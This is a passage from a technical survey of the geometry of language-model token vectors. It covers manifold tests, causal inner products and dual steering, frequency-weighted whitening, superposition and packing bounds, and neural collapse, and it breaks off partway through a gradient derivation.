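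| Model | Tokens | Rejections of a manifold | Rejections of the looser hypothesis | Median dimension, small r | Median dimension, large r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

About one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, which is close to the rate expected by chance at the authors' threshold of 0.001 if the p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. The authors state that they are corrected, and the smallest, about 3 in 100 million for GPT-2, is far too low to be due to chance. So some of the failures are real, and one is enough to reject a manifold in the strict sense, but the totals are harder to interpret.

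The variation in dimension is more persuasive. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but at small distances the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have estimated dimensions from 20 to 531. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently crumpled surface could still pass through all the points, because the test applies only below a distance that depends on how sharply the surface bends. They estimated this distance by inspecting plots.

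The results of Robinson and colleagues conflict with the claim by Lee and colleagues that the embeddings lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and their test is the better evidence on this point. But the map view doesn't require the embeddings to lie on such a surface. A vocabulary is a finite set of separate items, and tokens with similar use can be neighbours without a smooth path of possible tokens between them. The result matters more for methods that assume such a path. UMAP, a popular program for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, fits a surface to any points it receives and doesn't warn the user when they don't lie on one. Robinson and colleagues also argue that prompts with irregular tokens should produce less stable answers, but they derive this from a theorem about generic transformers and don't test it experimentally.

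## The view that softmax, not Euclidean distance, defines the geometry

Neighbour lists, clusters and estimates of dimension all rely on Euclidean distances or cosines between token vectors. A language model only uses token vectors to score hidden states, by taking the dot product of each token vector with the hidden state, and never computes distances or cosines between them. On this view, one should judge the cloud's geometry by its effect on the softmax probabilities, and two tokens are close if the model gives them similar probabilities across many contexts.

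Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training doesn't single out an inner product, because an invertible change of coordinates leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Choosing an inner product therefore requires a further principle, and they base theirs on how concepts combine in language.

### The causal inner product

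Park and colleagues define a concept as something about the output that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the switch from male to female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The switches from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word can't be changed into both French and Russian at once.

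Each concept has a direction u in the space of token vectors. If the male-to-female concept is linear, "queen" − "king" and "woman" − "man" are both positive multiples of its u. Each concept also has a direction ℓ in the space of hidden states. For male-to-female, adding ℓ to h makes the output more female without changing its language. Adding ℓ changes the log-odds between tokens i and j by $(w_i-w_j)\cdot\ell$, so ℓ must have a positive dot product with u and a dot product of zero with the direction v of every separable concept, such as language. ℓ can meet these conditions without being the same vector as u.

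Now suppose there is an inner product $u^\top M v$ under which separable concepts are orthogonal. Then $\ell = Mu$ has the required properties, since its dot product with v is $u^\top M v = 0$. Park and colleagues call this a causal inner product. To find M, they assume that if one picks a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its score on one concept is uncorrelated with its score on any separable concept. Whether a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the inverse covariance of the token vectors:

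$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,v,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w)=\frac1V\sum_i (w_i-\mu)(w_i-\mu)^\top$$

Here μ is the mean token vector. The derivation determines M only up to d free positive numbers, which Park and colleagues set to 1 for convenience, stating that they have no principle for choosing them. The choice doesn't affect whether the d basis concepts in their theorem are orthogonal, but it does affect the angles between directions that mix several of these concepts. The theorem also requires as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, which would be 4,096 in the model they tested.

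The inverse covariance does solve the coordinate problem. If an invertible matrix T multiplies every token vector, the covariance becomes $T\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,T^\top$, and

$$(Tu)^\top\big(T\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)\,T^\top\big)^{-1}(Tv)=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}\,v$$

Shifting the cloud changes nothing either, because u and v are differences between token vectors. In the toy cloud, A − C is (3, 1) and B − C is (1, 3), and the ordinary cosine between them is 0.6. Multiplying the first coordinate of every token by 10 raises the ordinary cosine to 0.97 but leaves the cosine under the causal inner product at 0.50.

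Whitening turns this inner product into the ordinary dot product. One subtracts the mean and multiplies by the inverse square root of the covariance:

$$g_i=\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1/2}(w_i-\mu)$$

The new cloud has the identity matrix as its covariance, so it spreads equally in all directions. The toy cloud has a variance of 1.33 along the diagonal through D and 1 across it, so whitening shrinks it by about 13 per cent along the diagonal and leaves the other direction unchanged. Multiplying the hidden states by $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{1/2}$ keeps the model's predictions the same. In these coordinates, u and ℓ are the same vector, which can be used both to detect a concept and to change it.

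### The test on Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and translations. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words, then checked whether the differences for pairs left out of the average pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, these differences matched the direction much more closely than those of random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts.

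Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. That is weak evidence by itself, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. The exceptions are more informative, as verb forms overlapped with each other and so did language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except the French–Spanish pair. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while English and German each have their own.

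They also steered the model by adding multiples of $\mathrm{Cov}(w)^{-1}u$ to its hidden state. After "Long live the", a large enough step in the gender direction made "queen" the most probable token and pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" stayed the same, as the theory predicts. But this last result adds little to the orthogonality measurements. At the final layer, W alone determines how much a given step changes the log-odds of two tokens, so they could have calculated it without running the model. In a better test, on real text, the direction from French to Spanish separated the hidden states of French and Spanish Wikipedia passages, and the gender direction did not.

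### Vectors for categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as being an animal, have no natural opposite and so no word pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to these concepts. Moving a hidden state in the "animal" direction must make animals more probable without changing the relative odds of more specific alternatives, such as mammals versus birds. Otherwise the direction would mix several concepts.

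This requirement has a strong consequence. If adding a unit vector ℓ to the hidden state mustn't change the odds of "dog" against "cat", the two tokens must have the same dot product with ℓ. The same goes for every pair of animal tokens, and for every pair of tokens that aren't animals. The dot products therefore take only two values, and a suitable choice of origin makes the lower one zero:

$$\ell\cdot g_i=\begin{cases} b & \text{if token } i \text{ is an animal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

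The number b gives the direction a length, so "animal" becomes a vector, $\ell_{\text{animal}}=b\,\ell$, that one can add and subtract. Real token vectors can satisfy this only approximately, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than the space has dimensions.

Two predictions follow. One concerns hierarchies, which Park and colleagues define by sets of tokens: mammals come under animals because every mammal token is an animal token. In the notation of *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online post about the paper, the prediction is

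$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})$$

Mammal tokens already have the full value b on the animal axis, so the step from "animal" to "mammal" should not move along that axis. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0) and "mammal" (2, 1.5). The step between them is (0, 1.5), which is orthogonal to "animal", although the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" have a cosine of 0.8. For the same reason, the direction from plant to animal should be orthogonal to the direction from mammal to bird.

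The other prediction concerns categories with several members, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish. Park and colleagues represent the category by the convex hull of its members' vectors. They predict that k members form a simplex, the shape with k corners that is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster by Park, Choe and colleagues, gives the condition that every possible set of probabilities for the members has a hidden state that produces it. If the vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish lay in a plane, the model couldn't adjust their four probabilities freely.

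They tested the predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and report that the measured geometry matched that hierarchy. Whether this is evidence about meaning is disputed, because *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* found the same orthogonality and simplices with random sets of words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also points out that the method covers only the unembedding layer and single-token concepts, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players.

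A hierarchy can also shape the cloud without exact orthogonality. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts from co-occurrence statistics that successive principal components will separate the branches of WordNet, broad categories first and finer ones later. This pattern appeared in word2vec vectors and large language model representations. The prediction fits the co-occurrence account of the cloud, in which dogs separate from roses before "dog" separates from "dogs", and does not rely on separable concepts.

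### The log-normaliser and the dual map

The causal inner product measures distance the same way throughout the cloud. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, argue that no fixed measure can be right, because the effect of a change in h on the probabilities depends on where h is. If one word already has nearly all the probability, a moderate change in h may have no visible effect, while the same change could alter which word is most likely when several have similar probabilities.

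Their theory rests on the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which they call the log-normaliser. For a model without biases,

$$A(h)=\log\sum_i e^{w_i\cdot h},\qquad p_i=e^{\,w_i\cdot h-A(h)}$$

(A(h) has nothing to do with token A.) To measure how far apart two hidden states are, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions. This is the average, under the first prediction, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities. Substituting the formula for $p_i$ gives

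$$\mathrm{KL}(P_h\,\|\,P_{h'})=A(h')-A(h)-\nabla A(h)\cdot(h'-h)$$

The right-hand side is the height of A's graph at h′ above its tangent plane at h. This gap is a Bregman divergence, which is never negative because A is convex. The divergence from h to h′ usually differs from the divergence from h′ to h.

The gradient in this formula is the average token vector under the model's prediction:

$$\varphi(h)=\nabla A(h)=\sum_i p_i\,w_i$$

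Park and colleagues call φ the dual map. It sends a hidden state to a point in the space of token vectors, which is useful because h and the token vectors do not belong to the same space. As long as the cloud isn't flat, different hidden states have different dual points. For the toy cloud with h = (1, 0.5), the dual point is

$$0.62\,(2,0)+0.23\,(0,2)+0.02\,(-1,-1)+0.13\,(0.3,0.3)\approx(1.26,\ 0.48)$$

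Because the weights are probabilities, the dual point always lies inside the convex hull, while a hidden state can lie outside it. Doubling h to (2, 1) takes it outside the triangle ABC but moves its dual point only to (1.70, 0.24). As h grows longer in the same direction, its dual point approaches token A at (2, 0) without reaching it.

The token nearest the dual point is not always the most likely one. At h = 0 the dual point is (0.325, 0.325), very close to D, but all four tokens have equal probabilities. Because D lies inside the hull, its logit can never be higher than all the others.

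### Two ways to interpolate

The two sets of coordinates define two straight lines between a pair of hidden states. Primal interpolation averages the hidden states, $h_t=(1-t)h_0+t\,h_1$. This averages the logits, so the new probabilities are proportional to $p_0^{1-t}p_1^{\,t}$, and a token gets a good probability only if it has a reasonable probability under both original predictions. Dual interpolation averages the dual points, and gives a good probability to any token that is likely under either prediction. Park and colleagues compare primal interpolation to AND and dual interpolation to OR.

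In the toy cloud, take one hidden state that favours A and another that favours B:

| Hidden state | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (2, 0) | 0.949 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| End, (0, 2) | 0.017 | 0.949 | 0.002 | 0.032 |
| Primal midpoint, (1, 1) | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.008 | 0.109 |
| Dual midpoint, about (1.82, 1.82) | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| Average of the two predictions | 0.483 | 0.483 | 0.002 | 0.032 |

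At the primal midpoint, D has more than three times the probability it had at either end, because it is equally likely at both. Park and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model. At the primal midpoint between a context that led to "Paris" and one that led to "Berlin", words that could follow either context, such as "the" and "called", became more likely.

They describe dual interpolation as a linear mixture of the two predictions, which is not exactly true for a language model. The last two rows of the table differ because two coordinates can't produce every possible distribution over four tokens. The dual midpoint is the softmax distribution with the same average token vector as the mixture, and also the one closest to the mixture in KL divergence. The midpoint and the mixture can differ much more in a model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions.

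### Dual steering

Researchers often steer a model with a linear probe, a vector β trained so that $\beta\cdot h$ predicts whether a concept is present. The usual method, which Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering, adds a multiple of β to h. They object that β is something one multiplies with a hidden state, so it belongs with the token vectors. Dual steering therefore adds it to the dual point:

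$$\varphi(h_t)=\varphi(h_0)+t\,\beta$$

Their theorem has two parts. Suppose we want to raise the probe's reading to c while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. We then minimise $\mathrm{KL}(P_{h_0}\|P_h)$ over all h with $\beta\cdot h=c$. The gradient of this divergence with respect to h is $\varphi(h)-\varphi(h_0)$, which must be parallel to β at the minimum. This is the equation for dual steering, so dual steering reaches the minimum if one exists.

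The second part concerns side effects. Pairs of tokens such as "father" and "mother" differ only in the target concept, here gender, and tokens such as "friend" are treated as neutral. If the probability of each paired token is the product of a gender probability, shared by all pairs, and a probability for the pair as a whole, the KL divergence is the sum of two terms. The first measures the change in gender and is the same for every h with the same probe reading. The second measures changes to everything else. Since the first term is fixed, dual steering minimises the second.

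In the toy cloud, let A and B be the pair and C and D be neutral, with steering from h = (1, 0.5) until A and B are equally likely. Euclidean steering along B − A ends at (0.75, 0.75) and raises D's probability from 0.132 to 0.146. Dual steering ends near (0.805, 0.805) and raises it only to 0.137. Some side effect remains because two coordinates can't keep the probabilities of C and D exactly fixed.

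The assumptions are strict. The probe has to give the right concept probability at every hidden state the theorem considers, including ones unlike anything in its training data. In a model without biases, the assumption about pairs also requires "mother" − "father", "aunt" − "uncle" and every other such difference to equal β exactly, while the Llama 2 measurements support only approximate alignment. Dual steering can still work when the assumptions fail, but the second part of the theorem no longer guarantees it.

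There is also a practical obstacle at the edge of the convex hull. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", the dual point is close to the line between them, and a step towards "mother" may leave the hull, where no hidden state has a dual point. Park and colleagues follow the path in small steps, each of which solves

$$\big(\mathrm{Cov}[w\mid h]+\alpha I\big)\,\Delta h=\varepsilon\,\beta$$

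Here $\mathrm{Cov}[w\mid h]$ is the covariance of the token vectors under the current prediction. They set α to 0.005, which makes the equation solvable even when the covariance is almost zero. But the added identity matrix reintroduces the ordinary dot product. When the prediction is nearly certain, the covariance is negligible and the step points along β, as in Euclidean steering.

Park and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. They took contexts from a web corpus in which the model gave at least 70 per cent of the probability to a few words in their base form, such as "maintain", and steered its predictions towards the third person, the "-ing" form, the past tense or French. As the target probability approached 1, dual steering moved less probability to neutral tokens than Euclidean steering did, and did better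 on measures of divergence and ranking for everything outside the target concept. In one example, when steering from "maintain" to "maintains", the Euclidean method shifted much of the probability to "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the two verbs.

Dual steering's advantage is hard to quantify because the paper reports it as curves, and it also depends on the probe. When the probe was the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, Euclidean steering often kept the divergence low as well, although the ranking of unrelated tokens still shifted. The probability assumption also failed, since dual steering gave a lower concept probability than real contexts did at the same probe reading. These results are for the final layer, but people usually steer models at intermediate layers.

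### The choice of token weights

The covariance in dual steering is also the curvature of A. For a small change δ in the hidden state,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_h\,\|\,P_{h+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}[w\mid h]\,\delta$$

At h = 0 every logit is zero and every token has probability 1/V, so the curvature of A equals the uniform covariance used in the causal inner product. Steering with the causal inner product therefore follows the same rule as dual steering, except that it uses the covariance from h = 0 at every h.

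Any other set of weights gives a different geometry. The table shows the cosine between A − C and B − C under the inverse covariance for three sets of weights, one of them an invented corpus in which A is common:

| Weights of A, B, C and D | Where they come from | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary dot product | 0.60 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Uniform, or h = 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | Invented corpus | 0.68 |
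| 0.62, 0.23, 0.02, 0.13 | Prediction at h = (1, 0.5) | 0.92 |

All three weighted cosines stay the same under a change of coordinates, so invariance is no reason to prefer one of them. Park, Choe and Veitch chose uniform weights because separable concepts can be correlated in ordinary text, for instance if a corpus of French is mostly about men. But uniform weights give a junk token as much influence as "the". Adding 10,000 tokens that the model almost never predicts would hardly change its outputs but could greatly change the uniform covariance.

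Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zipfian Whitening* for weighting words by their corpus frequency. Each row of an embedding matrix represents a word type, so an unweighted average over rows gives "the" and "isotropy" equal weight, although "the" occurs about a million times as often. Their method whitens the vectors as usual but weights every average by word frequency. They tested it mostly on older word vectors, using a benchmark that compares similarity scores for sentences with human ratings. Vectors from GloVe, a method from 2014, scored 46.2 unmodified, 52.2 after uniform whitening and 66.9 after weighted whitening. Vectors from word2vec scored 56.0 after uniform whitening and 66.5 after weighted whitening.

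These large gains don't settle the question for unembedding matrices. Frequency weighting removes more of what common words share, so rare words count for more, and rare words matter most when comparing sentences. Yokoi and colleagues also got better scores when they took the frequencies from the test data, so the best weights depend on the task. In their own theory, standard softmax training corresponds to uniform weights and word2vec to frequency weights.

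There is a separate reason to consider frequency for a language model. If its predictions, averaged over a corpus, match the token frequencies, the frequency-weighted covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{freq}}(w)=\mathbb E_h\big[\mathrm{Cov}[w\mid h]\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_h\big(\varphi(h)\big)$$

The first part is the average curvature of A over real contexts, and the second is the spread of those contexts' dual points. Frequency weights reflect the model's actual predictions, but they mix how uncertain those predictions are within a context with how much they vary between contexts.

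### What the final normalisation fixes and what it leaves open

Training can't identify an inner product for a softmax layer on its own, where the hidden state can be any vector, and the case for a special inner product began from this point. But in a complete transformer, the final normalisation confines the normalised state $\hat h$ to a sphere. Once the gain is folded into W, this already makes the ordinary inner product the preferred one. A causal inner product is therefore an additional choice, which the freedom of the softmax doesn't require.

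The sphere also weakens the case for uniform weights, because they match the curvature of A at h = 0, where a normalised state can never be. In GPT-2 small, every $\hat h$ is about 28 units from the origin. Interpolation and steering at the final layer can also move states off the sphere. In the toy example, both endpoints have length 2, but the primal midpoint has length 1.41 and the dual midpoint about 2.58. The softmax is defined for these vectors, but the network could not have produced them.

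None of this shows that ordinary distances are the meaningful ones. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same, and the normalisation only narrows that choice. What ordinary distance measures depends on the hidden states. Averaged over a corpus, the squared log-odds between tokens i and j are

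$$\mathbb E\big[((\tilde w_i-\tilde w_j)\cdot\hat h)^2\big]=(\tilde w_i-\tilde w_j)^\top\,\mathbb E[\hat h\hat h^\top]\,(\tilde w_i-\tilde w_j)$$

If hidden states were spread evenly over the sphere, $\mathbb E[\hat h\hat h^\top]$ would be the identity, and the result would be the squared Euclidean distance between the folded token vectors. Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the directions in which a model's internal vectors varied least and lost little accuracy, so real hidden states are probably far from evenly spread. If so, $\mathbb E[\hat h\hat h^\top]$ is a better basis than the identity or the inverse covariance for measuring how differently the model treats tokens. Estimating it requires running the model on text, and the estimate will depend on the text chosen.

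## The view that the cloud is a packing of nearly orthogonal directions

A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. On the packing view, training spreads the vectors out so that they interfere with each other as little as possible, and most individual angles are just a by-product of fitting tens of thousands of vectors into a few hundred or a few thousand dimensions. Many other readings of the cloud depend on the angle between two token vectors carrying information, which the packing view gives reason to doubt.

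Interference is the change in a token's logit that comes only from its vector's overlap with another token's vector. If a hidden state points exactly along one token's vector, every other token gets a logit proportional to its cosine with that vector. Tokens at a right angle get zero, and the others gain or lose score. Researchers call it superposition when a model stores more directions than it has dimensions and tolerates the overlap.

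### The smallest possible overlap

Some overlap is unavoidable, and a short calculation gives its scale. Scale every token vector to length 1 and stack the results as the rows of a V × d matrix U. The d eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $U^\top U$ add up to V, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared cosines. Since d numbers with a total of V have squares that total at least V²/d,

$$\sum_{i,j}\cos^2\theta_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lambda_k^2\ \ge\ \frac{V^2}{d}$$

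V of the terms on the left compare a token with itself and equal 1. Removing them and dividing by the V(V − 1) remaining terms gives the Welch bound, from 1974:

$$\text{mean squared cosine}\ \ge\ \frac{V-d}{d\,(V-1)}$$

For GPT-2 small, the lowest possible mean squared cosine is 49,489 / (768 × 50,256), or 0.00128, compared with 1/d, or 0.00130, for random directions. That is only 1.5 per cent lower, so a mean squared cosine close to 1/d can't show that training has packed the directions.

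More than one arrangement can also reach the bound. In the plane, four vectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees reach the minimum of 1/3, and so do four at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The toy cloud scores 0.5. The first arrangement contains two pairs of exact opposites. Squaring penalises cosines of −1 and +1 equally, but in a softmax, opposite vectors hardly compete, because a hidden state that raises one logit lowers the other.

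The largest cosine is a better test of packing. Guha started with sets of random unit vectors and moved them apart numerically to make the largest cosine as small as possible. The minimised values fitted $\sqrt{1.293\,\ln(V/d)/d}$ well. Extrapolated to the size of GPT-2 small, this formula gives about 0.08, whereas Guha's fit for random vectors that were not moved apart gives about 0.21.

### Overlaps in the output heads of open models

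In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) analysed the unembedding matrices of four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They scaled each row to length 1 and computed the absolute cosine of every pair. The mean squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the model's width, although they call the data quite noisy and didn't fit a line. No row had length zero, so every token has a vector, and they conclude that language models are in strong superposition.

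They didn't centre the rows, which matters because the mean squared cosine is the square of the average cosine plus the variance. Luisto's figures for GPT-2 small, an average of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.05, give a mean squared cosine of 0.075. That is nearly 60 times the minimum, so the uncentred cloud is far from an ideal packing, but almost all of the 0.075 comes from the average. If all tokens share one equally strong offset, removing it leaves cosines with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 and a mean square about four times the minimum, which is moderately close to an ideal packing.

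### The link to the fall of loss with width

Liu and colleagues wanted to explain why larger models have a lower loss, or prediction error. They adapted a toy model that Anthropic published in 2022. The model receives a list of features, most of them zero, compresses it to d numbers with a matrix, and reconstructs the list with the same matrix. They controlled superposition through weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

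With enough weight decay, the model kept roughly the d most frequent features and dropped the rest. Its loss was then the total frequency of the dropped features, so how it fell as the width d grew depended on how frequencies were distributed. Replacing decay with a term that pushed each vector towards length 1 gave every feature a vector, and the loss then came from squared overlaps between vectors. This loss fell approximately as 1/d for three quite different frequency distributions, with fitted exponents between 0.89 and 1.01. It fell faster only when frequencies were very skewed, more so than those of tokens in text.

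For the real models, Liu and colleagues measured the loss on four text collections and fitted

$$L=\frac{C}{d^{\,\alpha}}+L_0$$

with C and α shared by all models and a separate $L_0$ for each combination of family and collection. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the overlaps predict.

The weak part of the argument is the step from the toy model to a language model. The toy model uses squared error, so the paper argues separately that cross-entropy, the loss of a language model, also depends on squared overlaps. It assumes that the hidden state has length 1, points at the correct token and has small dot products with all other tokens, then expands the loss in those products. The squared term is the lowest-order term that depends on width. But in a real transformer the normalised state has length √d, so a chance cosine of 1/√d gives a token a logit about as large as the length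 of its folded vector. This logit doesn't shrink as width grows, so the expansion holds only if the folded vectors are much shorter than 1.

Depth is also a confounder, because wider models in these families usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the losses from limited width and limited depth fall at similar rates. An exponent near 1 is compatible with their explanation, but it doesn't show that crowding among token vectors causes the loss.

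Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that even in the toy model, the 1/d law holds only above a critical width. Above that width, every feature has a vector and the loss falls as about 1/d. Below it, the model gives some features vectors of appreciable length and the others vectors of almost zero length, even when all features are equally frequent. The critical width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once.

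Guo and colleagues also studied features that occur with unequal frequencies, as tokens do. Frequent features took up more of the space and overlapped less with the others, and the loss was lower than with equal frequencies. In an even packing, each token of GPT-2 small would get 768/50,257, or about 0.015, of a dimension. The toy model suggests that "the" should get more than that and a rare token less, so a good packing for language would be uneven. Guo and colleagues say their results have yet to be verified for other architectures and losses.

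### Guha's tolerance and the two classes of model

Guha measured near-orthogonality in the input embeddings of dozens of open models. The measure is a tolerance, ε, equal to the mean of all pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations. It is meant to separate incidental similarity from real relationships between tokens.

The models fell into two classes, with none in between. In the first, ε is above 0.2, average cosines are typically 0.1 to 0.9, and nearly all the models have tied weights. In the second, ε is below 0.1 and the cosines cluster tightly around zero, with a slight positive shift and a longer right tail. Guha can't fully explain the split, since both classes contain tied and untied models.

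For random directions, ε would be 2/√d, which makes a useful comparison:

| Model | Weights | d | ε | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | separate | 2,048 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Llama 2 7B | separate | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | separate | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 3 27B | tied | 5,376 | 0.074 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | tied | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 9B | tied | 3,584 | 0.398 | 0.033 |

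The vectors in all six models are less orthogonal than random vectors. Guha notes that ε tends to fall as width increases in the second class and suggests that larger models may be closer to orthogonal, but ε also falls with width for random vectors. Relative to chance, Llama 3.1 405B is less orthogonal than TinyLlama.

The comparison also undermines Guha's claim that trained embeddings pack far more directions than random ones can. Guha argues that a standard formula for random vectors allows only 277 directions at Llama 2 7B's tolerance, ε, while the model has 32,000 tokens. But the formula limits the largest cosine between any two vectors, whereas ε is a threshold that some pairs exceed. By Guha's measure, 32,000 random vectors would be closer to orthogonal than the trained ones. The estimate that Llama 2 7B has room for 40 million directions is unreliable for the same reason, and because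 it depends exponentially on ε².

Only the tied models in the table provide evidence about the unembedding matrix, and their results differ. The directions in Gemma 3 27B are fairly close to orthogonal. Qwen2.5 3B has an ε of 0.21, which implies a mean squared cosine of at least ε²/5, or about 0.009, whatever combination of mean and standard deviation produces that ε. This lower bound is about 18 times the minimum possible value.

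Guha found that in untied models, the cosines among unembedding rows are distributed noticeably differently from those among input embeddings. A token's own input and output vectors are nearly orthogonal in these models, which makes sense because part of the input embedding passes through the network unchanged, as each layer adds to the internal vector without replacing it. If the token's output vector pointed in the same direction as its input embedding, that part would raise the token's own logit and favour repeating it, and most words don't follow themselves. A tied model uses the same vector for input and output, so its layers have to counteract this effect. Untied models avoid this constraint but have twice as many token vectors to fit into the same space.

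### Where real clouds depart from an ideal packing

Real clouds contain many close pairs, unlike an ideal packing. In the input embeddings that Guha examined, the most similar pairs include variants of the same word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats", and some tokens are the nearest neighbour of ten or more others. Korun's same-cluster antonyms also have cosines too high to result from chance and a common offset alone.

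Overlap between two tokens' directions is harmful mainly when the tokens don't fit the same contexts. "Cats" and "dogs" are both good continuations of "I like", so overlap between them does little harm there, and Liu and colleagues accept that such contexts pull tokens together. The packing view can therefore hold for the great majority of pairs, and the map view for the close ones.

Random starting vectors are already nearly orthogonal, and unrelated pairs would stay that way if training left them alone, so it is harder to show that training makes most of the vectors nearly orthogonal. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps of frequent features in the toy models usually varied less than those of random vectors, which is a sign of real packing. However, their comparison covers only the toy models, and the long right tail in real clouds is evidence against packing.

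### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in image classifiers in 2020, is a possible reason for token vectors to spread out evenly. It happens when training continues after a classifier makes no more errors on its training data. The hidden states of each class shrink to a single point, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each row of the output matrix lines up with the mean of its class.

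Wu and Papyan (2024) explain in *Linguistic Collapse* that language models violate every usual condition for equal angles of this kind. Such angles require at most d + 1 classes, and a vocabulary is far larger. Tokens also differ enormously in frequency, training usually stops after a few passes through the data, and the same context can have several correct continuations. In TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, over half of the sequences begin "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma.

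Wu and Papyan trained small models on TinyStories, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens, and averaged the hidden states that preceded each token. In larger models, the average cosine between these means fell to about 0.001. This is weak evidence of spreading, because they centred the means first. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that centring fixes the average cosine of K vectors of equal length at −1/(K − 1), whatever their arrangement, and withdraws his earlier claims that relied on this average. Wu and Papyan also report that the cosines became more variable, but they divide the standard deviation by the mean, and this ratio can rise just because the mean approaches zero.

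The measure based on distances is more convincing. The class means became more evenly spread over a sphere as the models grew. Among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data, this evenness accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss. However, the rows of W did not align with the class means at larger scales, so an even spread of the means doesn't imply an even spread of token vectors.

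Abrahao grouped tokens into categories and found that categories with more distinct tokens tended to have shorter average unembedding rows, whereas an ideal collapse would give every category's average row the same length. The trend appeared in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and grouping tested. Abrahao attributes it to weight decay, which acts on each row separately, so a long average row adds more to the total penalty in a large category. Any test of this explanation has to allow for a similar effect from averaging, since the mean of n nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length is about 1/√n as long as each of them.

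The hidden states themselves don't collapse. In 13 of the 14 models that Abrahao measured, 79 to 91 per cent of their variance was between different contexts for the same next token. More training wouldn't remove it all, because the model needs some of this variation. If context affects the choice between tokens a and b, h has to vary along the direction $w_a-w_b$. For two tokens, Abrahao proves that

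$$\mathbb E\,\|h-\mathbb E h\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)\,I}{\|w_a-w_b\|^2}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average probability of a when the choice is between a and b, and I measures how much the context reveals about that choice. If the two are equally common and the context almost always settles which one comes next, the right-hand side is about 2.8 divided by the squared distance between their vectors. The closer two such token vectors are, the more the hidden states must vary to tell them apart.

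## The view that the cloud's shape is an imprint of training

On the imprint view, several of the cloud's most visible features, including its offset from the origin, come from how training updates the token vectors and how often each token occurs in the training text. Each vector starts at a random position, and training only moves it in many small steps. Packing and neural collapse instead describe arrangements that would work well for a model if training reached them.

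### The gradient on one token vector

At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative log-probability of the token t that actually comes next. For a model without biases,

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_t=-w_t\cdot h+\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h}$$

Differentiating the second term with respect to $w_i$ gives $p_i h$. The first term contributes −h if i is the correct token and nothing otherwise. Adding up the positions n in a batch gives the whole gradient:

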